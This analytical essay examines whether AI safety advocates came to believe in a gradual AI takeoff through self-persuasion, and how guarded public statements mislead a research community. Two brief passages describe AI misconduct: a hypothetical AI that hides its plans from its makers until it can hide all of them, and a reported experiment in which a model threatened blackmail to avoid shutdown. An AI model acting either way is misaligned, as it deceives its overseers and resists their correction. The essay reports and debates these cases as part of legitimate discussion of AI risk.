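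Self-persuasion should therefore have been strongest among advocates who were machine-learning researchers, such as Amodei and Christiano, because they were speaking to colleagues whose judgement they respected. An adviser in Washington who mentions terrorists to win over a senator is more like the people who did it for money.

### Four predictions

If advocates persuaded themselves that takeoff would be gradual, four things should be true:

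1. They described takeoff as gradual, or left its speed out, before they expected it to be gradual.
2. Those who did more outreach changed their minds more.
3. Their public and private statements drifted apart, and then their private views caught up.
4. When the penalty for sounding outlandish fell, their beliefs moved back.

People who already expected a gradual takeoff may have chosen the gradual framing because they believed it, or progress in AI may have changed everyone's mind. These rival explanations make different predictions.

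| | Self-persuasion | Belief led to the framing | Progress in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came first | The gradual description | The gradual belief | New results |
| Who changed their minds | Those who adapted their message most | Nobody needed to | Anyone who followed the results |
| Public and private views | Drift apart, then meet | Agree throughout | Move together |
| When the penalty falls | Belief moves back | No change | No change without new results |

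The record covers only a few prominent people:

| Person | Earlier view of takeoff | Later view |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | 2008: gradual | About 2019: gradual |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2008: sudden | 2021: sudden |
| Paul Christiano | 2018: probably slow, with a 30 per cent chance of fast | Later: 40 to 50 per cent fast, but under 10 per cent truly abrupt |
| Ben Garfinkel | At first: convinced by the classic arguments | 2020: doubted a sudden jump |
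| Dario Amodei | 2017: very unsure | 2026: wants enforced delays between generations of AI |

### Did the gradual description come first?

Some people's belief in a gradual takeoff clearly did not come from the public framing. Hanson, an economist, argued against a sudden takeoff in a long public debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, six years before *Superintelligence* and eight before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, when there was no accident framing for his views to match.

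He was still a gradualist in about 2019, when interviewers asked him, Christiano, Ernest Davis, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave why they were relatively optimistic about AI. All five researchers seemed to expect progress without a sudden jump. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought developers would probably fix problems as they appeared, a reason Christiano and Gleave also mentioned. Another argument was that AI advances through many small improvements, with no single great insight.

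The interviewers had sought out optimists, so they were likely to find gradualists. It is more informative that the gradualists included Davis, a critic of Bostrom's book whom Amodei and his co-authors had cited in 2016. Davis had never held an alarming belief that he could soften. If he and Hanson could reach a gradual view without doing outreach for the AI safety movement, Christiano could have done so too.

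Several of the five said they didn't understand the views of people at MIRI, who mostly expected a sudden takeoff. This fits self-persuasion slightly better. Schwardmann and colleagues traced part of the debaters' shift to the effort they put into finding arguments for their own side, and someone who spends years on the arguments for gradual progress may likewise never learn the other side's. But researchers in any field understand their own school best, so the gap could have arisen without self-persuasion.

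Shah's public language matched how serious he believed the risk was. He put the chance that AI would be safe without extra effort at about 90 per cent, so a listener who heard only that he was an optimist would have missed the roughly 10 per cent chance that it wouldn't be.

Garfinkel changed his mind in the direction self-persuasion predicts. He found the classic arguments quite convincing at first, but by 2020 he thought they took for granted what he called a "brain in a box" scenario, in which years of unimpressive AI are followed, within perhaps a day or a month, by one system about as clever as a person. He thought other paths were at least as plausible. AI had been taking over tasks one by one, such as chess and recognising images, and a system's generality is a matter of degree. By the time one machine could do everything a person can, the world might already be full of machines that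 did most things better than people.

Garfinkel seems to have reached his view by examining the arguments. He worked at the institute that Bostrom ran, where doubting Bostrom's best-known argument was not the safe choice. He also said he had always been a little uneasy that nobody could describe the danger concretely. The lack of a concrete description was one of the things that put machine-learning researchers off, so he and they may have been responding to the same weakness.

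He was more troubled by the state of the replacement arguments. Some newer ones didn't depend on a sudden jump, and he found them plausible, but many consisted of "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". He wasn't comfortable with people spending millions of dollars and changing careers on that basis.

Tom Sittler had noticed the same change in his 2019 essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. Bostrom's case had combined misaligned AI, a sudden jump in ability and a likely catastrophe. Christiano and others then argued that misaligned AI was a risk without relying on a sudden jump, while some people focused on misuse or war between great powers. Sittler found it hard to tell which argument motivated people, and asked them to say which one did.

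Nothing in Sittler's or Garfinkel's account shows that advocates first described takeoff in a respectable way and later came to believe the description. It does look suspicious when people abandon a premise and keep the conclusion, and for a while the movement's concern about AI rested partly on arguments that nobody had set out at length. But people seem to have been protecting the belief that AI risk matters, which they held before the outreach began. Some may also have had good reasons for gradualism that they hadn't yet written down.

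### Does outreach change minds, or attract people who already agree?

Nobody has checked whether advocates who did more outreach changed their views more. Yudkowsky is a poor test of whether softening a message changes the speaker's beliefs, because he never softened his. He has addressed the public for decades and still expects a sudden takeoff. In Higgins and Rholes's experiment, people's memories took on the slant of what they had said, so stating a view bluntly should strengthen the speaker's belief in it.

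If someone did the comparison and found that the people who do most outreach are the firmest gradualists, it would prove very little, because the two should go together anyway. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022), by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains why. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does today, so people who already worry about extinction will have to do most of the alignment work themselves. In a slow takeoff, many of the problems show up early in ordinary commercial systems and industry puts a lot of effort into fixing them, so those people should look for problems that industry is likely to miss.

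Anyone who expects a slow takeoff has more reason to spend years working with mainstream researchers than someone who expects a fast one. In a slow takeoff, those researchers will do much of the important work, and they'll do it better if they already know and trust people who have thought about the hardest cases.

A small calculation shows how strong this sorting could be. Say that a year of working with mainstream researchers is worth 10 units if takeoff is slow and 2 if it is fast, and a year of independent research is worth 5 either way. Someone who thinks a slow takeoff has probability *p* should choose the mainstream if

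10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 5, which means *p* > 0.375

If 100 researchers have values of *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 62 of them choose to work with the mainstream. Those 62 give a slow takeoff an average probability of 69 per cent, and the other 38 give it 19 per cent. A survey would show a gap of 50 points even though nobody had changed their mind. Self-persuasion on the scale of the debating study would add 3.5 points, too little to detect in a survey of 100 people.

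An advocate who expects faults in weak systems to give early warning of faults in strong ones is describing that view accurately when they call the danger an accident continuous with today's faults. Christiano's work fits this well. He expected a gradual takeoff, helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and then ran experiments with other machine-learning researchers.

His essay defining slow takeoff came two years after the paper, so the dates alone don't rule out the opposite order. To separate the two explanations, an organisation could randomly choose which staff give talks to officials this year and ask all staff for their odds before and after. With 40 staff, it could detect a shift of 35 points but probably not one of 3.5.

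### What people said to friendlier audiences

Self-persuasion predicts a period in which advocates say one thing to officials and another to friends. OliviaJ was in that position in Washington in 2023, when she was tempted to talk to officials about terrorists instead of an AI takeover. She was well aware of the difference and disliked it, and there is no sign that it was shrinking. The laboratory results would predict this, since she was adapting her message to get something from the listener.

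Her growing sympathy for cautious colleagues may be self-persuasion, or she may have learned how government works.

Christiano is a better case for checking whether advocates believed what they said about takeoff. In September 2021 he defended his view that takeoff would be gradual to Yudkowsky, in a written chat that they later published. If he had adopted this view to please machine-learning researchers, he could have dropped it in that chat, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI would have thought more of him for predicting a sudden takeoff.

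Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how the world works, and hardly at all about how to describe it. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Yudkowsky answered that a small change in design can make a huge difference in results. His example was that chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have, but can't get even a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano's essay had already responded to this example by saying that evolution didn't select apes for being useful, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, but Yudkowsky didn't think that removed the problem.

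Yudkowsky also gave an example in which an AI's abilities improve smoothly but its behaviour changes suddenly. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of its plans from its makers has good reason to wait until it can hide all of them, because its makers would catch it if it acted sooner. He expected the world economy to grow at about its usual rate until the day everybody died.

He suspected that Christiano's essay was biased by wishful thinking rather than by a wish to seem respectable. He thought people enjoy imagining that a dramatic event will prove them right and that governments will then adopt the policies they favour. The response to Covid gave him little reason to expect that governments would. If he was right, some people expect a slow takeoff because it is a more hopeful story, and they could have come to believe it without ever speaking to an official.

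Christiano's private views may have differed from his public ones at first and come to match them by 2021. Only an early private record could rule this out. But the movement as a whole never converged on gradualism. Some of the experts Euan McLean interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 still expected a sudden takeoff.

### What happened when the penalty fell

By the middle of 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement about extinction, and researchers could discuss the subject much more easily. If pressure to seem respectable had been sustaining advocates' beliefs, those beliefs should then have started to revert. *Adjusting shared reality*, by Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, offers some laboratory support for this. It reports that speakers' memories change when their connection with the audience changes after they have spoken.

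Christiano's odds of a fast takeoff did rise, but his odds of a truly abrupt jump fell. If he had been returning to a belief he had suppressed to please others, he should have moved towards the abrupt jump, the more outlandish view.

Amodei's position has changed more visibly. In 2017, a year after the accident paper, he told Robert Wiblin that he was hugely uncertain how fast things would go. In September 2026 he called for AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

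The proposed wait is a clue to how fast a takeoff he has in mind. Suppose five successive models each help build the next. If each step takes nine months, the whole process lasts almost four years, and five waits add 10 to 15 months, or about a quarter to a third. If each step takes a week, the process lasts 35 days, and the waits add 300 to 450 days, making it roughly ten to fourteen times as long. The rule would be useful in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one it would provide nearly all the time anyone had to respond.

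Ten years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* played down extreme scenarios, its first author wants a law that makes most sense if AI might soon improve itself very quickly. This is evidence against the idea that describing the risks as accidents had led him to expect a long, gradual transition. He could have expected a fast takeoff before 2016, changed his mind under pressure, and changed it back when the pressure lifted, but there is no evidence that he held that view before 2016.

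His motives in 2026 are also open to question. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from rules that hold back their rivals. Whatever it proposes, a public plan from the head of an AI company is weak evidence of what he privately believes.

Progress in AI explains the change more simply. In 2017 a machine that helped to build its successor was a thought experiment, and in 2026 AI systems do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. That would worry even someone who had never spoken publicly about AI risk. Progress can also push beliefs the other way. In the early 2020s each language model was somewhat better than the last and useful well before it could do everything a person can, roughly as gradualists had predicted.

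The timing also favours this explanation. In October 2024, more than a year after he signed the extinction statement, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how AI might improve the world. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He rejected the idea that it would transform everything within seconds or days, partly because experiments take time, a doubt he had raised with Wiblin in 2017. By 2024 the penalty for predicting something more sudden had fallen considerably, but his answer had hardly changed.

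## How guarded public statements mislead a community about itself

A community's beliefs can drift even if no member changes their mind, because people join and leave every year. Newcomers learn what the experts expect largely from what the experts say in public. If many experts share their strangest views only with friends, newcomers will misjudge what experts believe and may pass the mistake on.

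### Hiding a view and misjudging a group

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. A private view is roughly what a person would say in a secret ballot. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses the idea to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled the country. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who publicly predicted the Shah's fall, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Many Iranians hid their desire for change while the opposition looked weak, which kept it looking weak.

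In Kuran's model, people take whichever public position gives them the largest total of two things:

value of a position = reputation gained + integrity kept

Suppose a researcher who expects a fast takeoff would gain 5 units of reputation by sounding like a gradualist and lose 3 units of integrity. She will sound like a gradualist. If more of her colleagues start talking openly about a fast takeoff, the gain might shrink to 2, and then she will say what she thinks.

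The model leaves out any effect on the community, because one ordinary person's statement hardly changes what everyone else believes. So 30 researchers can each make a sensible choice and together give a very misleading picture, including to one another. *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran's article on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe, argues that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, "including themselves", about whether an uprising could succeed.

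Psychologists call the resulting mistake pluralistic ignorance. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the concept to Floyd Allport and defines it as group members systematically misjudging their peers' attitudes, feelings and private behaviour. It can arise even if nobody says anything false. If people who expect a fast takeoff leave speed out of their talks while gradualists mention it, an audience will misjudge how common each view is.

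People can overestimate or underestimate how common a view is in their community. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compares people's views in 11 countries with their guesses about what others think. In seven countries, people underestimated how many others saw humans as the main cause of climate change, by as much as 12.3 percentage points in Brazil. In the other four, they overestimated it, by as much as 17.3 points in China. So even if alarming views are penalized in a community, we can't assume that its members underestimate how many others hold them.

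### What a newcomer would infer

In a hypothetical community of 100 researchers, 50 privately expect a fast takeoff and 50 expect a slow one. Of those who expect a fast takeoff, 20 say so in public and 30 speak only in gradual terms. The 50 who expect a slow takeoff all say so in public.

Suppose that 50 of 100 experts expect a fast takeoff, but 30 of those 50 describe a slow one in public because it sounds more respectable. A newcomer who takes the public statements at face value will conclude that only 20 of the 100 expect a fast takeoff.

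Someone who knows that 60 per cent of the people who expect a fast takeoff hide it can correct the count:

20 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 50

This better-informed observer also knows that 30 of the 80 people who speak in gradual terms don't believe what they are saying, but can't tell which 30. The observer therefore suspects every sincere gradualist because others are insincere.

The correction also depends on knowing how many people hide their view, which in real life is the hard part:

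| Assumed share of fast-takeoff believers who hide it | Estimated number who expect a fast takeoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 30% | 29 |
| 60% | 50 |
| 80% | 100 |

The same 20 public statements could come from a community in which a fifth of the members expect a fast takeoff or from one in which everybody does. An observer who assumes that the statements hide members' real views can therefore be as wrong as one who takes them at face value.

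Leaving speed out misleads people less than speaking in gradual terms. If the 30 guarded researchers had said nothing about speed, the newcomer would have counted 20 statements for a fast takeoff and 50 for a slow one, and put the share expecting a fast takeoff at 29 per cent. If 30 of the gradualists had also said nothing, the count would have been 20 to 20, which is the right proportion. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left speed out on behalf of all six authors, so it needn't have misled anyone about how opinion was divided.

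Now suppose that ten of the 100 researchers, chosen at random, leave each year and ten newcomers replace them. The newcomers adopt the two views in the proportions they hear them expressed, and those who come to expect a fast takeoff hide it as often as their older colleagues do. Each year the group that expects a fast takeoff loses 10 per cent of its members and gains newcomers equal to 4 per cent. After ten years it has shrunk from 50 to 27, even though nobody has changed their mind since joining.

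This exaggerates the effect, because newcomers to AI safety also read the arguments as well as counting how many experts hold each view. If half the newcomers ignored the experts and split evenly based on the arguments, the number would fall to 39 instead. That drift is still noticeable, and a historian could easily mistake it for the result of the gradualists winning a debate.

### How a few candid speakers can release the rest

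In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have started. One person needs nobody else, one needs a single rioter, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If someone who needs two rioters replaces the person who needed only one, nobody joins the first person after the window breaks. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker.

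The same reasoning applies to the 30 guarded researchers. Say that ten of them will speak openly once 23 colleagues do, ten more once 30 do, and the most cautious ten once 40 do. At present 20 people speak openly, so none of the 30 moves. Then a few of the most cautious decide to speak anyway:

| Cautious researchers who speak anyway | Number who end up speaking openly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 21 |
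| 2 | 22 |
| 3 | 50 |

The third person brings the total to 23, which is enough for the first ten to speak openly. That makes 33, which is enough for the next ten, and 43 is enough for the last seven. But if the second group of ten had needed 35 open colleagues instead of 30, the process would have stopped at 33. Nobody could have known beforehand which would happen, because people don't publish their thresholds.

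A visitor who saw the number rise from 20 to 50 in a month would probably conclude that some new result had persuaded 30 researchers, even though none of them had changed their forecast. Kuran thought historians make a similar mistake about revolutions. Once hidden grievances become public, a writer can build almost any explanation from them and make the revolution look inevitable.

Real people are less predictable than the ones in these models. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each person sometimes act too early or too late. A little of this randomness made the outcome depend less on the exact thresholds and could start a cascade that would otherwise never have begun, especially in a large group. Cascades still seem to be uncommon, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses simulations to test whether Kuran's theory explains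 why political cascades are possible but rare.

A cascade also requires people who are hiding their views. If only 20 researchers expect a fast takeoff and all of them already say so, a call for candour will produce no new statements. It will also produce none if 30 more are hiding that view and each is waiting for the others to speak first. Silence after such a call is therefore hard to interpret, which mattered in the dispute that broke out in 2023.

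### The 2023 dispute over tactical silence

In October 2023, Connor Leahy, the head of the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused much of the AI safety community of misleading the public. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), they wrote that when they talked to researchers, investors and politicians about halting progress towards artificial general intelligence, too many people told them that a halt would be wonderful but was infeasible. By their account, these people therefore asked for something more modest and avoided mentioning the halt so that officials would take them seriously, while being careful not to say anything false.

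Leahy and Alfour called this lying, which they defined as hiding beliefs in a way that predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever the person's intentions. They thought many people in the community believed that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards general AI, and that without a stop there is more than a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. In their view, these people instead publicly praised responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They accused Paul Christiano, whose work had shaped these policies, of "the loudest silence".

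Leahy and Alfour's other argument was about coordination. When they called for a halt, listeners told them that most AI safety experts disagreed. If many of those experts privately agreed, their silence made the call look more extreme than it was and made it harder for the next person to make. People who felt that public opinion left them no room to speak were helping to keep it that way. As a remedy, Leahy and Alfour imagined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Christiano's research group stating the belief in a press release, safety staff at the companies repeating it, and everyone then working openly towards a common plan. In terms of the threshold model, the most influential people would speak first.

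Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He said he often pointed out that the risk would be lower if the world could agree to build AI later and more slowly. He usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult, so he expected it to require clearer evidence of danger.

The public record suggests that Christiano was open about how large he thought the risk was. That month Control AI, the campaign that later briefed British lawmakers, had a truck circling Parliament Square with a video of him putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent and the overall chance of doom at 50 per cent. But Leahy and Alfour were also asking for a statement that progress should stop, and a person can be open about a danger while holding back their view of the ideal response.

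Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the people under attack held the belief at all. He pointed out that a pause in training larger models is very different from a halt to all progress, including progress in chips and algorithms, and that experts disagree about which would help. He put the overall risk at roughly 35 per cent, and thought that good scaling policies, if a regulator required them, could reduce the risk to below 5 per cent, partly by forcing a stop where one seemed necessary.

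Those two numbers are compatible. Suppose, to add two invented ones, that there is one chance in three of getting good rules and that the risk without them is 50 per cent:

⅓ × 5% + ⅔ × 50% = 35%

Someone with these odds thinks everyone is in great danger on the present course but denies that only a complete halt could bring the risk below 10 per cent. Leahy and Alfour's sentence blurs the two claims, so they may have heard private agreement with one and reported it as agreement with the other. Greenblatt still accepted part of their criticism, agreeing that it is "sketchy" to avoid saying true things to keep one's respectability and gain power.

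Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected that Leahy and Alfour had presented very little evidence that Christiano was hiding his beliefs. He argued that nobody should accuse another person of bad faith without very strong evidence, because once you treat someone's words as a calculated move, you can no longer learn anything from them. In the invented community, Neyman's worry is about the 50 sincere gradualists, because an accuser who can't tell them from the 30 guarded researchers will be wrong most of the time.

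Other readers attacked the definition of lying. Daniel Filan noted that if he never mentions taking iron supplements once a week, people will wrongly assume that he doesn't, but preventing all such mistakes would mean telling everyone an enormous number of trivial facts. An omission is more serious when the listener would care about the missing fact and expect to hear it. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Leahy and Alfour also posted the essay, a reader compared supporters of scaling policies to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15. Campaigning for $15 is honest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20.

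Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, then did more or less what the essay had asked. He wrote that he would press a magic button that stopped progress towards general AI for 50 years. But he didn't think a general pause was good policy for a real government, and he saw little need for everyone to announce their view of the button. In private conversation he would have counted as a secret supporter of a halt, but he had an ordinary reason for not campaigning for one.

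The coordination argument is still good, since a community can misjudge itself even if everyone in it speaks truthfully. However, Leahy and Alfour didn't establish how many people were hiding agreement with them. They reported many private conversations but gave no count, and the person they criticised most prominently denied the charge.

### Omission, emphasis and substituted reasons

Part of the quarrel arose because "hiding one's beliefs" covers several practices that mislead listeners about different things. Anna, the imaginary researcher who expects a week-long takeoff, could do any of these:

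| Practice | What Anna does | What her listeners may get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Talks about a faulty trading program and never mentions takeoff | Whether she expects a fast takeoff |
| Selective emphasis | Mentions a fast takeoff once in an hour about fraud | How much it matters to her |
| Substituted reasons | Wants a reporting rule because of a fast takeoff but argues for it by talking about terrorists | What would change her mind |

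Will MacAskill told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in 2022 that his first book, *Doing Good Better*, was narrower than what he and his colleagues in effective altruism actually thought. He had wanted to include much more about animals, for instance, but his publishers didn't want the book to be too weird. A reader would have had no way to notice the omission.

Eli Tyre had talked to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating grants. In the discussion under Leahy and Alfour's essay, he wrote that many of them said only things they believed but left out important beliefs that sounded too extreme. They might warn about biological weapons, which they did consider a real danger, without mentioning an AI takeover. He would call this a lie only if someone asked directly about a takeover and the answer implied a lower risk than the speaker believed.

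Readers tested this standard on Jason Matheny's reply to a senator, which Oliver Habryka had criticised as evasive. Arthur Conmy pointed out that the senator had ended by asking how fast things were moving and when the harder problems might arrive, so "I don't know" could have been an honest answer about dates. Ben Pace checked the recording and found that the senator had also asked about apocalyptic risks, and that the two other witnesses had addressed them. Pace concluded that Matheny had avoided the question without actively misleading anyone, and Conmy mostly came to agree.

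Speakers can also choose their emphasis to make a danger more vivid. In 2025 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its model, placed in a fictional company, threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being shut down. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". The results were real, but an official who remembers only the blackmail may not realise that the researchers designed the scenario partly for its effect on officials.

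Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who has worked in the Trump White House, gives the clearest account of substituting one reason for another in public. He told Wiblin that he originally entered the field to defend open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He feared that a few AI companies would become so powerful that ordinary people could no longer stand up to them. In public he talked more about innovation and the spread of technology, to suit his arguments to the "locally optimal discursive environment", which Wiblin paraphrased as saying things that make sense to people. Ball added that the public arguments were also true.

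So his readers would have misunderstood him even if every sentence he published was sincere. If an economist had proved that open models do nothing for innovation, those readers would have expected him to change his mind, but he would have had little reason to. A useful test for any public argument is whether the speaker would give up the recommendation if the argument failed.

Experts who give substitute reasons in public can also lead their community to work on the wrong question. If they support a testing rule because they expect a fast takeoff but always defend it by citing terrorism, younger researchers will study terrorism. If the threat of terrorism turns out to be small, the rule loses its public justification, and experts who then bring up takeoff will seem to have just invented an excuse.

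Ball isn't a typical member of the AI safety community and disagrees with many of its policies, so the habit isn't limited to that community. He also told Wiblin that he holds back for a different reason. He would bet his own money on his expectations about AI, but he wants more confidence before he recommends laws that affect everyone. His public advice would therefore differ from his private beliefs even if he had no fear of ridicule.

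### Complaints about candour in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI renewed the complaint, this time mainly against Anthropic and people around Open Philanthropy, describing a culture of "caginess, soft-pedaling, and trying-to-sound-reassuringly-mundane". His main evidence was that Dario Amodei says different things in different places. Asked on stage, Amodei had put the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 per cent. But Anthropic had never displayed such a warning on its front page, and Amodei had told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" and that it might be best to practise on more immediate ones. Bensinger thought it indefensible for someone who expected extremely powerful AI within a few years to say this.

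He proposed judging a company by the average of its statements, weighted by how visible the company makes each one. The newcomer in the invented community needs this measure because newcomers hear the most visible statements first. One frank sentence in a long interview does little to correct a hundred cheerful announcements, even though it protects the speaker from being accused of hiding anything.

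Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that Amodei and Holden Karnofsky had both stated their fears many times. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, had called the situation terrifying and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development. Alexander accepted that Open Philanthropy worded things carefully, but he saw nothing wrong with that and thought it reached some people MIRI had put off. He thought that when Amodei sounded calmer than MIRI, it was mainly because Amodei really disagreed with MIRI.

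Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who knows many of the people involved, agreed with Alexander on that point. He believed Amodei sincerely puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 5 per cent. The 25 per cent might include other disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship. Shlegeris considers the lower estimate far too low, but Amodei could be wrong about the risk without hiding his views. Shlegeris also said that Open Philanthropy's AI staff had never pressed him to play down his concerns. Bensinger apologised for his sloppy wording and accepted that many of the staff had reasonable views, but maintained his criticism of Anthropic.

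Bensinger and Shlegeris had already argued about a short, critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that MacAskill wrote in 2025. Bensinger took him to mean that the leading companies were sensible and that alignment was going well. This astonished Shlegeris, who understood that MacAskill put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 5 per cent, found this frighteningly high and considered the companies reckless. The review had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important", but Bensinger said he had read this as a polite phrase that could describe a risk of one in 10,000.

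Bensinger and Shlegeris, two professionals who follow the debate closely, read the same page and disagreed about what MacAskill, a prominent colleague, believed. Bensinger blamed MacAskill for being cagey and himself for being overconfident. Shlegeris thought the text was clear and that Bensinger had looked for a hidden meaning in it. Both explanations fit the invented community, where guarded speakers mislead trusting listeners and also teach suspicious ones to disbelieve people who are being straightforward. MacAskill took no part in the exchange, so both men were partly guessing about his views.

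One critic in a LessWrong discussion guessed that people are more likely to face a deliberate effort to mislead them in the AI safety community than in a political party, a religion or a large corporation. The critic thought its members were unusually competent and unusually willing to plan what others should believe. Someone who had spent ten years in the community replied that they had never seen such planning in person. They also objected that the main examples, the fraudulent exchange FTX and a small group called Leverage, were extreme cases and therefore weak evidence about everyone else.

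Another defence is that public statements don't matter much. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, an Open Philanthropy grant-maker credited most of the practical progress on AI risk, including export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, to dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. In this view, public argument might be necessary but is a small part of the work. This is a fair answer to someone who wants louder campaigning, but it doesn't help newcomers, who can't see the private work and still have to infer what the people doing it believe.

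### Is any of this evidence about takeoff speed?

Ball and MacAskill have admitted to gaps between their public and private views, Ball on open-source AI and MacAskill on effective altruism. OliviaJ described the temptation to talk to officials about terrorists instead of extinction. None of them said they had publicly described a gradual takeoff while expecting a fast one. Leahy and Alfour's accusation was about a halt to AI progress, and Tyre's observation was about the kind of danger people mention.

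Amodei's disputed word "distant" and the senator's question to Matheny were about when dangerous AI will arrive, not how quickly it will then improve. Someone who expects a week-long takeoff in 30 years could sincerely call it distant. Shlegeris also doubts that Amodei believes intelligence far above the human level would make a very large difference. If Shlegeris is right, Amodei has a sincere reason not to predict a sudden takeoff.

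People in these disputes who discussed takeoff did so openly. MacAskill's review defended "a gradual ramp-up to superintelligence", and even Bensinger, who suspected him of being less than candid about other views, didn't suggest that he privately expected a sudden jump. A commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay argued against a pause because AI might advance suddenly once it ended, making a dangerous fast takeoff possible. Nobody there seemed embarrassed by the idea of a fast takeoff, but LessWrong is about the most receptive place online for it, so these examples are weak evidence of what the same people tell a minister.

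A survey could settle much of the question. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes to tattooed teachers, explains that detecting pluralistic ignorance means comparing what people privately think with what they believe others think. For takeoff, a researcher could anonymously ask 100 people who work on AI risk whether they expect a fast takeoff, what they have said about it in public, and how many of their colleagues they think expect one. Suppose that 20 per cent have publicly predicted a fast takeoff. The other two answers would then show what was going on:

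| Privately expect a fast takeoff | Average guess about colleagues | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | Guarded statements have misled the community |
| 50% | 50% | People hide their view, but their colleagues know it |
| 20% | 20% | Public statements give an accurate picture |
| 20% | 50% | People suspect hidden views that don't exist |

With 100 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error on the estimate of private opinion would be about ten percentage points, small enough to distinguish 50 per cent from 20 per cent. Leahy and Alfour's readers would have learned more from a similar survey about a halt to AI progress than from another round of accusations and denials.
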